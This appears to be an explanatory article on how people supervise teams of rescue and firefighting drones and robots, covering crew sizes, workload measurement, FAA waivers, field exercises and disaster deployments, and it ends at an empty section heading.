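# Human supervision of large robot teams in search and rescue and firefighting

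## Rescue robots, their supervisors and current practice

Fire and rescue services use robots to search for missing people, map fires and look into places they would rather not send a crew. The robot is usually a small drone with a camera, sometimes a ground vehicle or a boat. For a long time, one person steered one machine. Current drones can take off, avoid obstacles and land on their own, so one person can have several in the air at once, and the job shifts from flying to watching. The supervisor is the person who oversees robots that act on their own and steps in when needed. A robot team is several drones or ground robots working on one mission.

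In an invented example, one pilot supervises four drones mapping the fire line (the edge where burning ground meets unburnt fuel) of a grass fire at night. The division of labour comes from Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article in which the American drone maker describes how one pilot handles four of its X10 aircraft. BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight", meaning flight beyond where the pilot can see.

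The pilot gives each drone a stretch of the line. The drone's software picks the route, taking account of terrain, buildings and altitude limits, and brings the aircraft home if the battery runs low or the radio link drops. If the aircraft goes out of control, a parachute opens. The pilot sees a map of all four drones and nearby air traffic, plus live video, flight data and alerts from each aircraft. With one click, the pilot can take manual control of a single drone or make all four pause, descend or return. The pilot also interprets the images, judging whether a glow on the east flank is a new fire, and decides which drone should go back for a second look and what to tell the incident commander, who runs the whole response.

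Suppose the heat camera on one drone freezes. The aircraft keeps flying along its stretch with a good battery and radio link, so no alarm sounds. The pilot sees the hillside as it looked four minutes ago, dark and quiet. This is a silent failure, a fault that raises no alarm. Skydio's list of automatic responses covers conditions the aircraft can detect, namely a low battery, a lost connection, loss of control and a blocked landing dock, but not a frozen picture. Somebody flying a single drone would probably notice that the image had stopped moving, but a pilot who divides attention evenly over four video feeds looks away from each one three quarters of the time. If nobody notices the fault before the commander moves an engine off the east flank, the silent failure has become an undetected one.

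### Three levels of human control

Under direct control, a person steers the robot continuously while watching through its cameras. This takes nearly all of the operator's attention, so one person cannot control a team this way. However, the operator notices many faults immediately because the robot stops responding to the controls.

When a supervisor must approve each action, the robot proposes an action and waits for an answer. A drone on the fire line, for example, might report a hot spot and ask to leave its route to inspect it. Engineers often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". It ensures that a person consents to each action, but the drone has to hover until the answer comes, and four drones can ask at the same time. Approval also does not protect against the frozen camera, because a drone that detects nothing will not propose an inspection.

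Under supervision with power to intervene, usually called "human on the loop", the robot acts unless somebody stops it. The supervisor has little to do while all goes well, but must notice when something goes wrong. If the supervisor misses a problem while looking at another screen, the robot carries on as if its action had been approved.

There are finer scales, such as the ten-level one that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. Real systems also mix the levels. The four-drone pilot above supervises with the power to intervene and can also take direct control of one aircraft. Roboticists call this shifting between levels adjustable autonomy. Drew (2021), in *Multi-Agent Systems for Search and Rescue Applications*, sees it as a way for a person to help several robots with hard navigation or identification tasks without the full workload of steering them. Drew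 also expects people to stay in the loop of disaster robotics for the foreseeable future because the consequences of failure are so serious, for example when a robot has to recognise a victim.

A buyer can learn very little about how people supervise a robot from the word "autonomous" on the product. Seneca, a Californian firm that makes firefighting drones, sells them as autonomous, but San Bernardino County (2025) called the company's Argo-1 "semi-autonomous" after watching a demonstration. A buyer learns more by asking who starts each action and who can stop it.

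### Workload and situation awareness

Two ideas from the study of pilots and control rooms run through the whole debate. Workload is how much of a person's mental, sensory and physical capacity a task takes up. Researchers most often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task the participant rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly he or she thinks the task went. In the full version the participant also goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks the one in each pair that mattered more. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, and the score is

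W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15,

where each r is a rating and each w a weight.

A hypothetical supervisor might rate mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 70 (4), effort 60 (3), performance 40 (2), frustration 50 (1) and physical demand 10 (0), for a weighted score of 66. Many studies skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which would give this supervisor about 52. Because the two versions produce scores that are not interchangeable, readers comparing experiments have to check which one the researchers used.

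The TLX records how hard a task felt but not whether the person missed anything, so the pilot with the frozen camera might well report a low workload. To find out what a person missed, researchers assess situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley defined these three parts, each of which builds on the one before. For example, a supervisor must first see that the picture from one drone has stopped, then understand that the east flank is now unwatched, then foresee that the fire could cross the road there before anyone looks again. A common test is to halt a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the participant where each robot is and what it is doing. A supervisor can have a low workload and poor situation awareness at the same time, which is perhaps the main concern when the robots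 mostly work well.

### What aviation rules allow

In the United States, Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rulebook for most commercial drones, requires a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the aircraft in sight throughout the flight. The Washington think tank CSIS says in *Beyond Line of Sight* that this seriously limits drones in disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. Part 107 also forbids one person from flying several aircraft at once. The FAA can waive both limits.

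Government agencies have an easier route. The FAA now expedites waivers under a different set of rules, Part 91, for public safety organisations that also qualify as public aircraft operators, and Skydio says over 1,100 have secured one for remote flights up to 200 feet. Volunteers do much of the searching, but according to the FAA's *Public Aircraft Public Safety Operation CoW COA FAQ*, volunteer fire departments and search-and-rescue groups typically do not qualify as public aircraft operators. They must go through Part 107, which has a near-equivalent waiver for flight beyond line of sight.

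Permission for one pilot to fly a team of drones is newer. Skydio dates the breakthrough to September 2025, when the FAA let a single pilot at the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department oversee up to four X10 drones. The New York Power Authority, an electricity utility, received a similar approval in January 2026. In March 2026 the FAA created a streamlined process, and 12 more agencies gained approval through it, including the police of New York City, San Francisco and Oklahoma City. Ten are police departments and two are sheriff's offices, so none is a fire department or rescue service.

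These details come from the company that sells the drones. The trade site DroneXL (2026) repeated the announcement and noted that it did not include the conditions of the individual waivers. The FAA's summary of its expedited process covers flight beyond line of sight, over people and over moving vehicles, but does not mention one pilot flying several aircraft. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* gives the company's account some support. It reports that the agency reviews public safety bodies' requests to fly several drones per pilot case by case, and typically limits the ratio to about one pilot to four drones, depending on automation and other factors. The ratio can be higher, since Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* includes an announcement by Sunflower Labs, a maker of security drones, that it received a waiver for one pilot and six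 aircraft.

Skydio says the FAA asks each applicant how a pilot can supervise several aircraft without loss of safety. The company answers that its software does so much of the flying that the workload stays manageable. That may be true, but Skydio gives no figures on whether a pilot supervising four drones notices a frozen camera.

On 1 April 2026, the FAA (2026) explained how it would use a further waiver power, which Congress gave it in Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* reports that the agency can use this power to waive any of its regulations for a drone flight, and that the applicant need not show a benefit to the public as a whole. As before, the flight must not adversely affect safety, or must be as safe as the rule would make it. The categories that the FAA considers suitable include infrequent flights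 of high social value, such as those for disaster relief and search and rescue.

These are all exceptions to the rules, granted to one applicant at a time. The general rule on flight beyond line of sight, Part 108, was still unfinished in early December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final text, which had been with the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July. Under one proposed change, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances. This would directly affect firefighting, where helicopters and tankers fly low over the same ground as drones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication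 and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

In the European Union, each country sets its own rules for emergency services' aircraft. Regulation 2018/1139, the basic law on aviation safety, excludes aircraft doing firefighting, search-and-rescue or police work on behalf of a public authority, unless a member state chooses to apply it. Private firms and volunteer groups that fall outside the exclusion come under Regulation 2019/947, which requires low-risk flights to stay within the pilot's sight. Other flights, such as one person flying a team of aircraft out of sight, generally need authorisation from the national authority, which bases its decision on a risk assessment.

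### What fire departments have bought

American fire departments are buying Seneca's robot team. According to TechSpot, when a camera, sensor or emergency call reports a fire, firefighters use an app to send its position to five drones and mark any areas to avoid, then launch the drones from a towed platform. The drones fly without anyone steering them, at about 30 miles an hour and a few dozen feet above the ground. They attack the fire one after another and return to base, where a technician refills them and swaps their batteries. The aim is to put out a fire within 10 to 15 minutes of its discovery. Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Fire to launch state-of-the-art fire drones as early as next year* (2026) explains that, over the fire, software calculates distance and wind speed and releases the load at a matching angle and speed.

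Seneca (2026) puts the capacity of five drones at about 500 gallons of finished foam per sortie, but finished foam is mostly air. TechSpot reports that each drone carries about 100 pounds of liquid, or roughly 60 gallons for all five.

The Aspen Fire Protection District in Colorado was the first to sign a contract with Seneca. In February 2026 Seneca announced the five-year deal, said that a single pilot could operate several of the aircraft, and promised delivery that summer. By autumn the department was saying the launch could come "as early as next year". It will pay about $500,000 a year, all from private donors. Deputy chief Andy Fisher wants to send the drones to remote lightning strikes before any firefighter gets there. The drones could be most useful at these sites, but a failure there would also be hardest to detect, because only the drones' own cameras would show whether the foam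 hit the fire.

For now the regulator has ruled that out. KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* reports the terms of a waiver the FAA gave Aspen in late October 2026. The department may fly up to 200 feet within Pitkin County, away from populated areas, and someone must keep the drones in sight at all times. To send one over a ridge, Aspen has to post a person on the summit or the far side who can talk to the pilots. Whatever the software can do, these terms require something much closer to a crew than a lone supervisor.

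San Bernardino County in California followed in October 2026 with a contract for five drones. Deliveries run through the first half of 2027, according to AVweb's *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones*, so the headline of Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload* is premature. Fire chief Dan Munsey's goal is to stop 90% of fires before they exceed 10 square feet. The county has published no results showing whether the fleet can do this. The announcement did not specify which FAA approvals one pilot would need to operate several aircraft, or how the drones would keep clear of crewed firefighting aircraft.

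These purchases are based on a series of demonstrations. San Bernardino watched one in December 2025. Infobae's *Drones autónomos con IA* (2026) reports that CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, held another with five aircraft on 15 July 2026. Seneca has also used the drones, with its own staff present, on prescribed burns in California, which are fires that crews light on purpose and keep under control. Joe Stutler, a firefighter with nearly 60 years' experience and no tie to Seneca or Aspen, told KJZZ that this is not enough. "I haven't seen any results," he said, and he wants data from real wildfires. He also said that he has very rarely seen even a 3,000-gallon drop put a fire out, so people on the ground will still have to do it.

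Seneca can reply to the objection about volume that its drones are for fires a few minutes old, where a small load may be enough. But that approach depends on detecting the fire early and hitting it correctly, and Stutler's first objection still applies to both. A prescribed burn already has a crew around it, so it tests the pump and the aim far better than it tests what happens when nobody is there to look.

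### The XPRIZE Wildfire contest

XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, required more autonomy than Seneca claims. In the autonomous track of its $11 million wildfire contest, robots had to find and put out fires with no human intervention. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* describes the finals near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. During each team's eight-hour trial, the organisers lit a controlled fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres, and the robots had 10 minutes to detect and extinguish it while leaving decoys such as a barbecue alone.

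Three of the five finalists withdrew before the trials. One was Data Blanket, whose drones were to map a fire's perimeter in real time, according to *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026), an announcement by PG&E, the Californian utility that co-sponsored the prize. That task is close to the mission at the start of this section. The three teams that flew were the defence company Anduril, the German sensor firm Dryad Networks and AURA Foresight, a late addition that XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes as building its system from off-the-shelf drones.

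Nobody won the grand prize. Anduril, which took first place in its track, failed to detect either of its first two test fires. XPRIZE (2026) announced on 23 September that it would award $4.55 million for what it called meaningful progress, including $1.05 million for a separate track on detection from space. T&D World's *XPRIZE and PG&E Award $3.5 Million to Teams* lists $1.2 million for Anduril, $800,000 for Dryad and $500,000 for AURA. Mouallem gives Anduril $2.2 million. Lockheed Martin sponsored a $1 million bonus prize for accurate detection, which would account for the difference.

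Anduril's two misses were silent failures, because the sensors did not pick up the fire. Everyone in Alaska knew about it at once, because the judges knew where the fire was and volunteers stood beside it, ready to put it out. A fire service using the same system would have seen no sign of the fire on its screen.

### Robots in real emergencies

Drew counted at least 40 documented disaster responses with robots from 2001 to 2021. Only four involved three or more robots at once. Two of those four, both with marine robots, had some degree of autonomy. Robots did not explicitly cooperate in any of the 40 responses. Drew concluded that robot teams were not ready for search and rescue.

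That count predates the waivers, and drones have since become ordinary equipment. KERO's *Kern County Fire Department unveils new drones to enhance first responder safety* reports that the California department used new drones with infrared cameras at a highway crash in fog, to adjust its plan and make sure everyone was accounted for. A photograph in Hossain (2026), *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*, shows federal specialists flying a drone on 30 August 2026 to find hot spots on the Timber Fire near Big Sur. The police in Fresno, California, have sent drones to 275 calls since March, and on 148 of them the pilot identified a person or vehicle of interest before officers arrived. Fenley, in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*, adds that pilots with the right training may fly several drones at a time, but does not say how often any have done so.

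Skydio's announcement explains what a pilot may do with four drones, but it too gives no count of emergencies in which a pilot did so. Police forces hold the approvals and fire departments have signed the contracts, but none of these accounts from real emergencies documents one person watching a team of robots.

### Three views on who should watch

People disagree about who should supervise the robots because there is so little experience to draw on. The answer depends on how much each added robot increases a supervisor's workload, how often supervisors miss a failing robot, how much a missed failure harms someone waiting for rescue, and whether software can detect the failures that supervisors miss.

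One view is that each robot needs its own human crew, because people who look after a single machine are the most likely to notice when it goes wrong. A second view is that one commander should direct the whole team, in groups rather than robot by robot, which frees scarce staff for other work. The US defence research agency DARPA used this approach in a swarm exercise. A third view is that the single supervisor should work with an artificial team member, software that also watches the robots, reports problems and proposes or takes action. NASA has studied this arrangement for wildfires.

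## The case for a human crew around each robot

The best-known advocates of a crew for each robot have taken robots to disasters themselves. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, works with the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), which joined 30 disaster responses from 2001 to 2018. In *From remote tool to shared roles* (2008), she and her colleague Jennifer Burke describe "remote presence" missions, in which people use a robot to see and act in a place that is too dangerous or too tight for them. A structural engineer, for instance, might want to look at a cracked column before a crew walks under it. The people watching "won't know what needs to be seen until they see it", so nobody can write the robot's instructions in advance. Murphy and Burke conclude that full autonomy brings no benefit on such missions.

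Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, reports that small robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble of the World Trade Center, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. People steered all of the robots, which found many sets of remains but no survivors. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that her group had originally expected all its robots to be autonomous. She counts the need for people and robots to cooperate among the group's biggest findings.

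On this view, a better autopilot takes over some of the pilot's flying, but the crew still has to do the looking. Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* extends the point to missions that software can fly from start to finish, such as mapping. A person still supervises those missions, and someone is always on call in case of a problem.

### Crew roles and the safe human-robot ratio

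The standard crew has three people. Murphy, Pratt and Burke (2008), in *Crew roles and operational protocols for rotary-wing micro-UAVs in close urban environments*, derived it from 38 flights on 14 missions, in which teams inspected damaged structures with miniature helicopters after Hurricanes Katrina and Wilma. Peschel (2012), in *Mission Specialist Human-Robot Interaction in Micro Unmanned Aerial Systems*, sets out what each person did:

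- The pilot steers the aircraft within sight and answers for its airworthiness.
- The mission specialist watches the live video, adjusts the camera and tells the pilot where to go.
- The flight director, who is also the safety officer, keeps track of the whole situation and can end the flight at any moment.

The pilot, mission specialist and flight director each watch something different, so each can catch different errors. The pilot is the one likely to see the aircraft drifting towards a power line. The mission specialist watches only the camera feed, so should notice if the camera freezes or is badly aimed. The flight director looks for hazards the other two miss because they are absorbed in their tasks, such as a bystander walking underneath or a helicopter approaching.

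Researchers use the term "safe human-robot ratio" for the number of people per robot that best protects the team, the bystanders and the machines without wasting staff. One way to find it is to ask what each person has to look at, and to merge two roles only if one person can safely keep both in view. If no roles merge, the crew is

N = V + P + 1,

where V is the number of vehicles, each with a pilot, P is the number of payloads (cameras or other sensors), each with a mission specialist, and the 1 is a flight director for the whole site. One drone with one camera needs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 people. Four drones with one camera each need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The small saving depends on one flight director being able to watch four aircraft. If the drones work in four separate valleys, each valley needs its own crew and the total is 12. The FAA's waivers for police let one pilot do the flying for four.

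The hurricane study was descriptive, so it can show that all three people in a crew had distinct work to do, but not how many more errors two would have made. Murphy cites an experiment that she and Burke ran in 2004, in which two responders sharing one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. She does not give the underlying rates. Even at face value, the result supports adding a second person when somebody is steering one robot, but it does not show that four self-flying drones need eight people.

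Peschel tested the division of labour with 26 emergency responders who had no experience of small drones. They inspected a staged chemical train derailment in Texas. In some trials they told the pilot where to point the camera, and in others they moved it themselves from a tablet. Most felt more confident and comfortable when they could both control the camera and talk to the pilot. Peschel concluded in 2012 that a separate pilot was necessary either way, but software has since taken over part of the pilot's job.

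### Human error in disaster deployments

For her 2014 book *Disaster Robotics*, Murphy reviewed 34 disasters. In an interview, *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, she counted 13 failures that ended a mission and attributed about 51% of them to human error. The cases are not a random sample, because she used the disasters for which data was available and had been at several of them herself. Six failures out of 13 would be 46% and seven would be 54%, so the 51% figure is reliable only as "about half".

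In a later presentation, CRASAR (2015) extended the count to 44 disasters and attributed 50% of the mission-ending failures to human-robot interaction. This category is broader than human error, because it includes problems such as a display that hides a fault from someone using it correctly. Murphy also said that when she reviewed the human errors, she traced them back to the designer. A larger crew may not prevent such failures, since three people looking at a bad display may all miss the same thing.

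Murphy explains the errors in terms of a limit on how much one person can attend to. The task, teamwork and the difficulty of understanding a distant place through a camera all use up that capacity, and errors become more likely when their combined demands exceed it. In an emergency, lost sleep, rough conditions and worry also reduce the capacity, so a crew can fail at a job it does easily on a normal day.

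Her main example is the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii in May 2018, where the pilots flew within a quarter of a mile of the volcano, often in respirators and deafening noise. On the third night, a squad had to fly a routine mapping mission three times because the drone had not recorded its images correctly. The next day, another drone hovered instead of climbing because a pilot had forgotten to reset an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the mainland. Murphy blames fatigue, which she thinks was the only thing that had changed. She may be right, but well-rested people also forget settings, and two incidents are too few to show that fatigue was the cause.

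Her model complicates her own case for a crew around each robot. It counts teamwork as one of the demands on the crew, so each added person takes some work off the others but also gives them more coordination to do.

Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in 2022, provides a better sample. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres reviewed the logs of all 34 drone missions that the state's task force flew in the first four days. They found 51 human errors, and only three missions had none. Four missions produced no usable data. The logs cover only human errors, so the share of all failures that people caused can't be calculated from them. The count is probably also low, because nobody recorded mistakes made in the air unless they spoiled the data.

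Most of the errors had little to do with watching a robot, so more pilots would not have helped. Thirty-five were breaches of procedure, nearly all after landing, when tired squads handed over files with the wrong names or in the wrong format.

Three of the four lost missions matter much more to the argument. On each, a software bug tilted the camera to the wrong angle after take-off. The drone then flew the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but all of them were useless for mapping. This was a silent failure, much like the frozen camera over the grass fire. The live picture on the pilot's display showed the horizon instead of the ground, and none of the three pilots noticed. Each time, commanders lost a day's data on a large area they badly wanted to see. Murphy and her co-authors suspect that the pilots took correct navigation as a sign that everything else was working.

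So a human squad standing by its drone missed the kind of fault it is supposed to catch. Data managers detected most of the errors at Hurricane Ian, seeing at a glance that the files were wrong when the squads came back in the late afternoon. Two of them, Murphy and Manzini, checked the output of nine squads. Their record supports giving somebody the sole job of looking at the pictures, preferably while the drone is still in the air, but it does not support assigning a separate person to do this for every drone.

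### The tunnel-accident exercise

The European research project NIFTi tried mixed teams of people and robots with firefighters from Germany and Italy. *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, by Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, describes three field exercises in 2011 that staged accidents with real robots and professional responders.

In January, firefighters in Dortmund steered a ground robot around crashed cars in a large garage. They spent about half their time just driving, which added to their mental load. They were still well aware of the robot's surroundings. On the maps they sketched, most objects were within a metre of their true position. This fits the claim that a person who works closely with one robot knows what is going on around it.

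July's exercise came closest to a full crew. Six people ran one ground robot and one drone, both under direct control, through sites that included a multi-storey house "on fire". A mission commander, the ground robot's pilot and a mission specialist sat in a control post, while the drone's pilot stood outside with two safety directors, one per robot. The formula gives five people because it allows only one safety officer. Communication overloaded this team. When the pressure rose and there was no strict protocol, radio and face-to-face conversation both became saturated, people took orders from several others at once, and each knew only about their own part of the operation. The safety directors had the best view of the robots, but the rules let them describe what they saw only if a robot was about to be harmed.

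Nine people around four drones would have more of this trouble, because three people form three pairs and nine form 36. Routing all communication through one commander cuts the 36 links to eight but makes the commander a bottleneck. In July the most effective teams were those whose commander took the lead, and the commander's stress varied with the radio traffic.

By December the researchers had a ground robot that could navigate on its own and accept spoken instructions, and they cut the team to three. The commander and the ground robot's pilot worked from a command post, while the drone's pilot stood in the field and talked to the commander by hand-held radio. The team had 40 minutes to assess a car accident in the first 25 metres of a real tunnel filled with debris and smoke. Every ground-robot pilot at first let the robot drive itself, but took back control after about 5 metres, where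 the route became harder and there was more to look at.

Kruijff and colleagues were not certain why the pilots gave up on autonomy. The robot was slow and sometimes failed, and it often stopped without indicating what was wrong, so the pilots had little reason to trust it. For the crew argument, the timing matters more than the cause, because the pilots gave up on autonomy just when the scene became demanding. A lone supervisor cannot take manual control of four robots that all reach the hard part at once. However, the robot dates from 2011, and a drone in open air has an easier job than a tracked vehicle among wrecked cars.

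### Area search and the shortage of crews

The argument from remote presence is strong for a robot inside a collapsed building but much weaker for drones that sweep a hillside or map a flood, because no expert needs a live view from each drone. Murphy's fallback is that someone must be on call, but one person can be on call for several drones. At Hurricane Ian, someone had to check the picture once, shortly after take-off. If each check takes half a minute, one person can check four drones in two minutes.

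A drone's job can change from searching to remote presence, though. Once it finds a person on the hillside, a medic may want to watch closely and ask for a different angle. It would then make sense for more people to work with that drone while the others carry on with less attention, but a fixed ratio of people to robots does not allow this.

Separate crews also create a risk. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, a squad set its drone to map an area that overlapped with its neighbour's, and the two aircraft arrived in the same place at the same altitude. One squad saw the danger, changed altitude and broke off its mission. Murphy could not tell whether the other squad had noticed. Having a second crew prevented a collision, but a single supervisor with both routes on one map might not have planned conflicting flights.

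The practical objection to Murphy and Burke is that there are not enough people, or they arrive late. For Hurricane Michael, two pilots drove about 18 hours from Texas after the storm came ashore, and eight of the team slept on cots some two hours from the damage. *Water, lava, and wind*, an account of three such deployments, reports that drone pilots often reach a disaster tired from the drive. Larger crews let people take turns resting, as squads with several pilots did in Florida, but they also put more tired people on the road. Murphy's own teams worked with less than the full crew: most squads at Hurricane Michael had a pilot and usually an observer to look out for other aircraft, which leaves the pilot to watch the camera image too.

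A robot's crew could work from a control room, where three people could be ready as fast as one. But that would still mean paying three salaries, and Aspen's fire department currently has to keep its drones in sight anyway.

Regulators have not settled how large a crew should be. An FAA review of 76 articles on crews and staffing found that operational needs should determine crew size. In *Best Practices to Reduce Fatigue in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Pilots*, Peres, Murphy and Mehta (2023) call for more research to inform standards and procedures on fatigue. The FAA's one-to-four waivers are the closest thing to a current American norm, but the agency grants them based on whether the flight is safe, and a safe flight can still fail its mission. At Hurricane Ian, mistakes in setting up and controlling the drones endangered no aircraft but caused four missions to fail.

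## The case for one person commanding a large robot team

Under the crew formula, 81 drones with one camera each would need 163 people. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, worked on a system in which one person directed a fleet of about that size. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude without qualification that one person can. Their evidence comes from a military exercise, but they expect the approach to suit disasters too, for example to inspect damaged infrastructure or find and track wildfires.

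On this view, a supervisor's load depends on the number of decisions to make, not the number of robots. "Search that building" is one decision whether the software sends three drones or thirty. The supervisor sets the goal, and the software works out which vehicles go and how they get there. A rough way to write this is

D = G + pN,

where D is the number of decisions per hour, G is the number of orders the supervisor gives to groups, N is the number of robots, and p is how many times an hour the average robot needs individual help. If 100 robots each need help once an hour, the supervisor faces more than one interruption a minute on top of the orders. If each needs help once in ten hours, there are only ten interruptions an hour. Commanding by goals keeps G small, but the load still grows with the fleet unless the robots also get themselves out of most trouble.

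### One order, from menu to landing

A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built the system for OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in towns. A swarm is a large team of robots that a person commands in groups rather than individually. The commander wears a virtual-reality headset and looks down on a three-dimensional model of the town. Most orders are plays, which are ready-made sets of steps that the commander starts with one command. DARPA calls a play a "tactic".

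To find out what is on the outside of a building, the commander points a hand controller at it and picks the "Surveil" play. A central program, the dispatcher, then looks for suitable vehicles nearby. This play needs a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras to view the walls and one with a downward-facing camera to view the roof. The commander can name particular vehicles instead, but that takes longer.

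Each drone plans its own route, climbs above the buildings and trees, flies across and descends to look at the walls. If other vehicles block it, it tries to find a way round. If it stays blocked, the commander can order a "Nudge", which makes the drone climb a little before it plans again. The batteries last only 10 to 20 minutes, so when one drone runs low, another can take over while the first flies home. When the play is complete, the drones return to the launch area and the play's symbol disappears from the model. If the play fails, a synthetic voice announces "Surveil failed".

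For a longer mission, the team writes a plan beforehand and tests it in simulation. The plan groups many plays into phases, and the commander starts each phase with a single signal. The first phase usually gathers information, and later phases act on it.

The commander can check for trouble by pointing at a vehicle in the interface, which brings up its battery level, its current task and whether its data is up to date. None of these would change if a camera froze. The commander would not see the frozen picture either, because the interface does not show live video. The team had tried video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, where the images were poor and the radio link had little spare capacity. The pilot of four drones over a grass fire, by contrast, can see a picture from each drone.

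### The 2021 field exercise

OFFSET ended with an exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban combat training. The robots had to gather intelligence, locate a high-value target and secure it. They were small commercial machines that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

Adams and colleagues report swarms of up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 virtual vehicles, which existed only in software but appeared on the commander's display like the real ones. These maximums were not all reached in the same fleet. The largest fleet of real vehicles listed for any shift had 110 drones and 30 ground robots, and two commanders shared command of it.

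The best test of a single commander came on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the commander tried to get everything moving at once. The team had 91 real vehicles ready, and 74 of them set out in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 virtual vehicles, and the number of different vehicles used reached 103, of which at least 12 must have been virtual. One person therefore directed about a hundred real and virtual robots in total, but not all at the same time.

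Two commanders took turns in shifts of 1 to 3.5 hours. The researchers recorded workload in 12 of the 20 shifts. Four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles because of rain.

The recordings produced 12,181 usable estimates of workload, one every five seconds. Of these, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, which amounts to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. None showed too little load. The paper reports 3.2% because it divides the overload estimates by the normal ones instead of by the total.

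The shift records also give weak support to Adams's view that load does not follow fleet size. The second commander's load, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 48.4 with 27 real vehicles, 48.7 with 55, and 50.5 with 91 on the visitors' day. This is only a hint, because the shifts also differed in weather, mission, number of virtual vehicles and much else.

### How the researchers estimated workload

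Adams and colleagues tracked the commander's workload minute by minute instead of using the TLX. The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise.

They divided workload into five parts: cognitive, auditory, visual, speech and physical. Software trained on earlier experiments took the last 30 seconds of sensor data and estimated each part it could. The overall score was

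W = 100 (R + M) / 70.4,

where R is the combined estimate from the sensors, M stands in for the parts that the sensors did not cover, and 70.4 is the highest raw value in the model used for scaling. With invented values of R = 24 and M = 10, the score is about 48, which is close to the average in the exercise. R would have to rise above 32 for the score to reach 60.

A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. The figure of 60 comes from IMPRINT Pro, a program for modelling workload. The group's earlier laboratory work, in which each person supervised one simulated aircraft, arrived at the same value. The exercise did not test whether someone with 90 robots starts to make mistakes at a score of 60 or well below it.

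Vision is the weakest part of the estimate. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average value from the model for visual load. One commander attributed 35% of the total load to vision, more than to anything else, and the other commander attributed 20%. An average value cannot rise when dozens of drones take off together, so the true peaks may have been higher than those recorded.

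Other errors raised the load estimate. Stress increased the commanders' heart rate and breathing, which the software counted as physical work even when they were barely moving. The noise meter failed for long periods, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. When asked during the shifts, the commanders reported an average load of 33, compared with an estimate of about 47. The 3% could therefore be too high or too low.

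### When the commanders were overloaded

The timing of the overload is more informative than the total because it shows what the commander found difficult. On the visitors' day, the commander launched a plan with eight plays within seconds, but 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The highest score of the whole exercise, just over 70, came when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still stuck over the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their work or the scenario's simulated enemies had disabled them. The longest spell of overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to count how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

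So commanding by goals made it easy to give the robots orders, but not to find out what had happened to them. A fire service would need an easy way to find out at least as much as an easy way to give orders.

Workload also rose when the commander could not leave the choice of vehicles to the software. At one point the dispatcher was assigning both real and virtual drones, and one commander had to pick out the virtual ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. That commander reported feeling "red lined". Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one at a time added to their workload. This supports Adams's view, because the work grew when the commander had to go back to managing robots individually.

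The exercise measured the commanders' workload but not how many failures they noticed, and two incidents show that the first can be a poor guide to the second. On 17 November, with gusts of 28 miles an hour, the commander launched a plan at 13:31 and the display did not update. Almost at once, drones of the oldest model began to fall, probably because the wind had tipped them too far to correct. The commander was indoors and could not see the town. Colleagues were asking for the drones back, but the commander could not give orders until the data returned, and started recalling them at 13:37.

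The next day, at about 14:35, both commanders lost contact with their vehicles and could only wait. Five minutes later, one commander's estimated workload was 33.6, the lowest at any point in that shift when the researchers asked for ratings. These commanders knew they had lost contact, but a supervisor who has not noticed a failure would have just as little to do.

One commander also described sending out vehicles while the display was at least half a minute behind: "We were flying blind." A delay that may not matter when drones are photographing walls is more serious if a helicopter is about to drop water through the same airspace.

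### What "one person" leaves out

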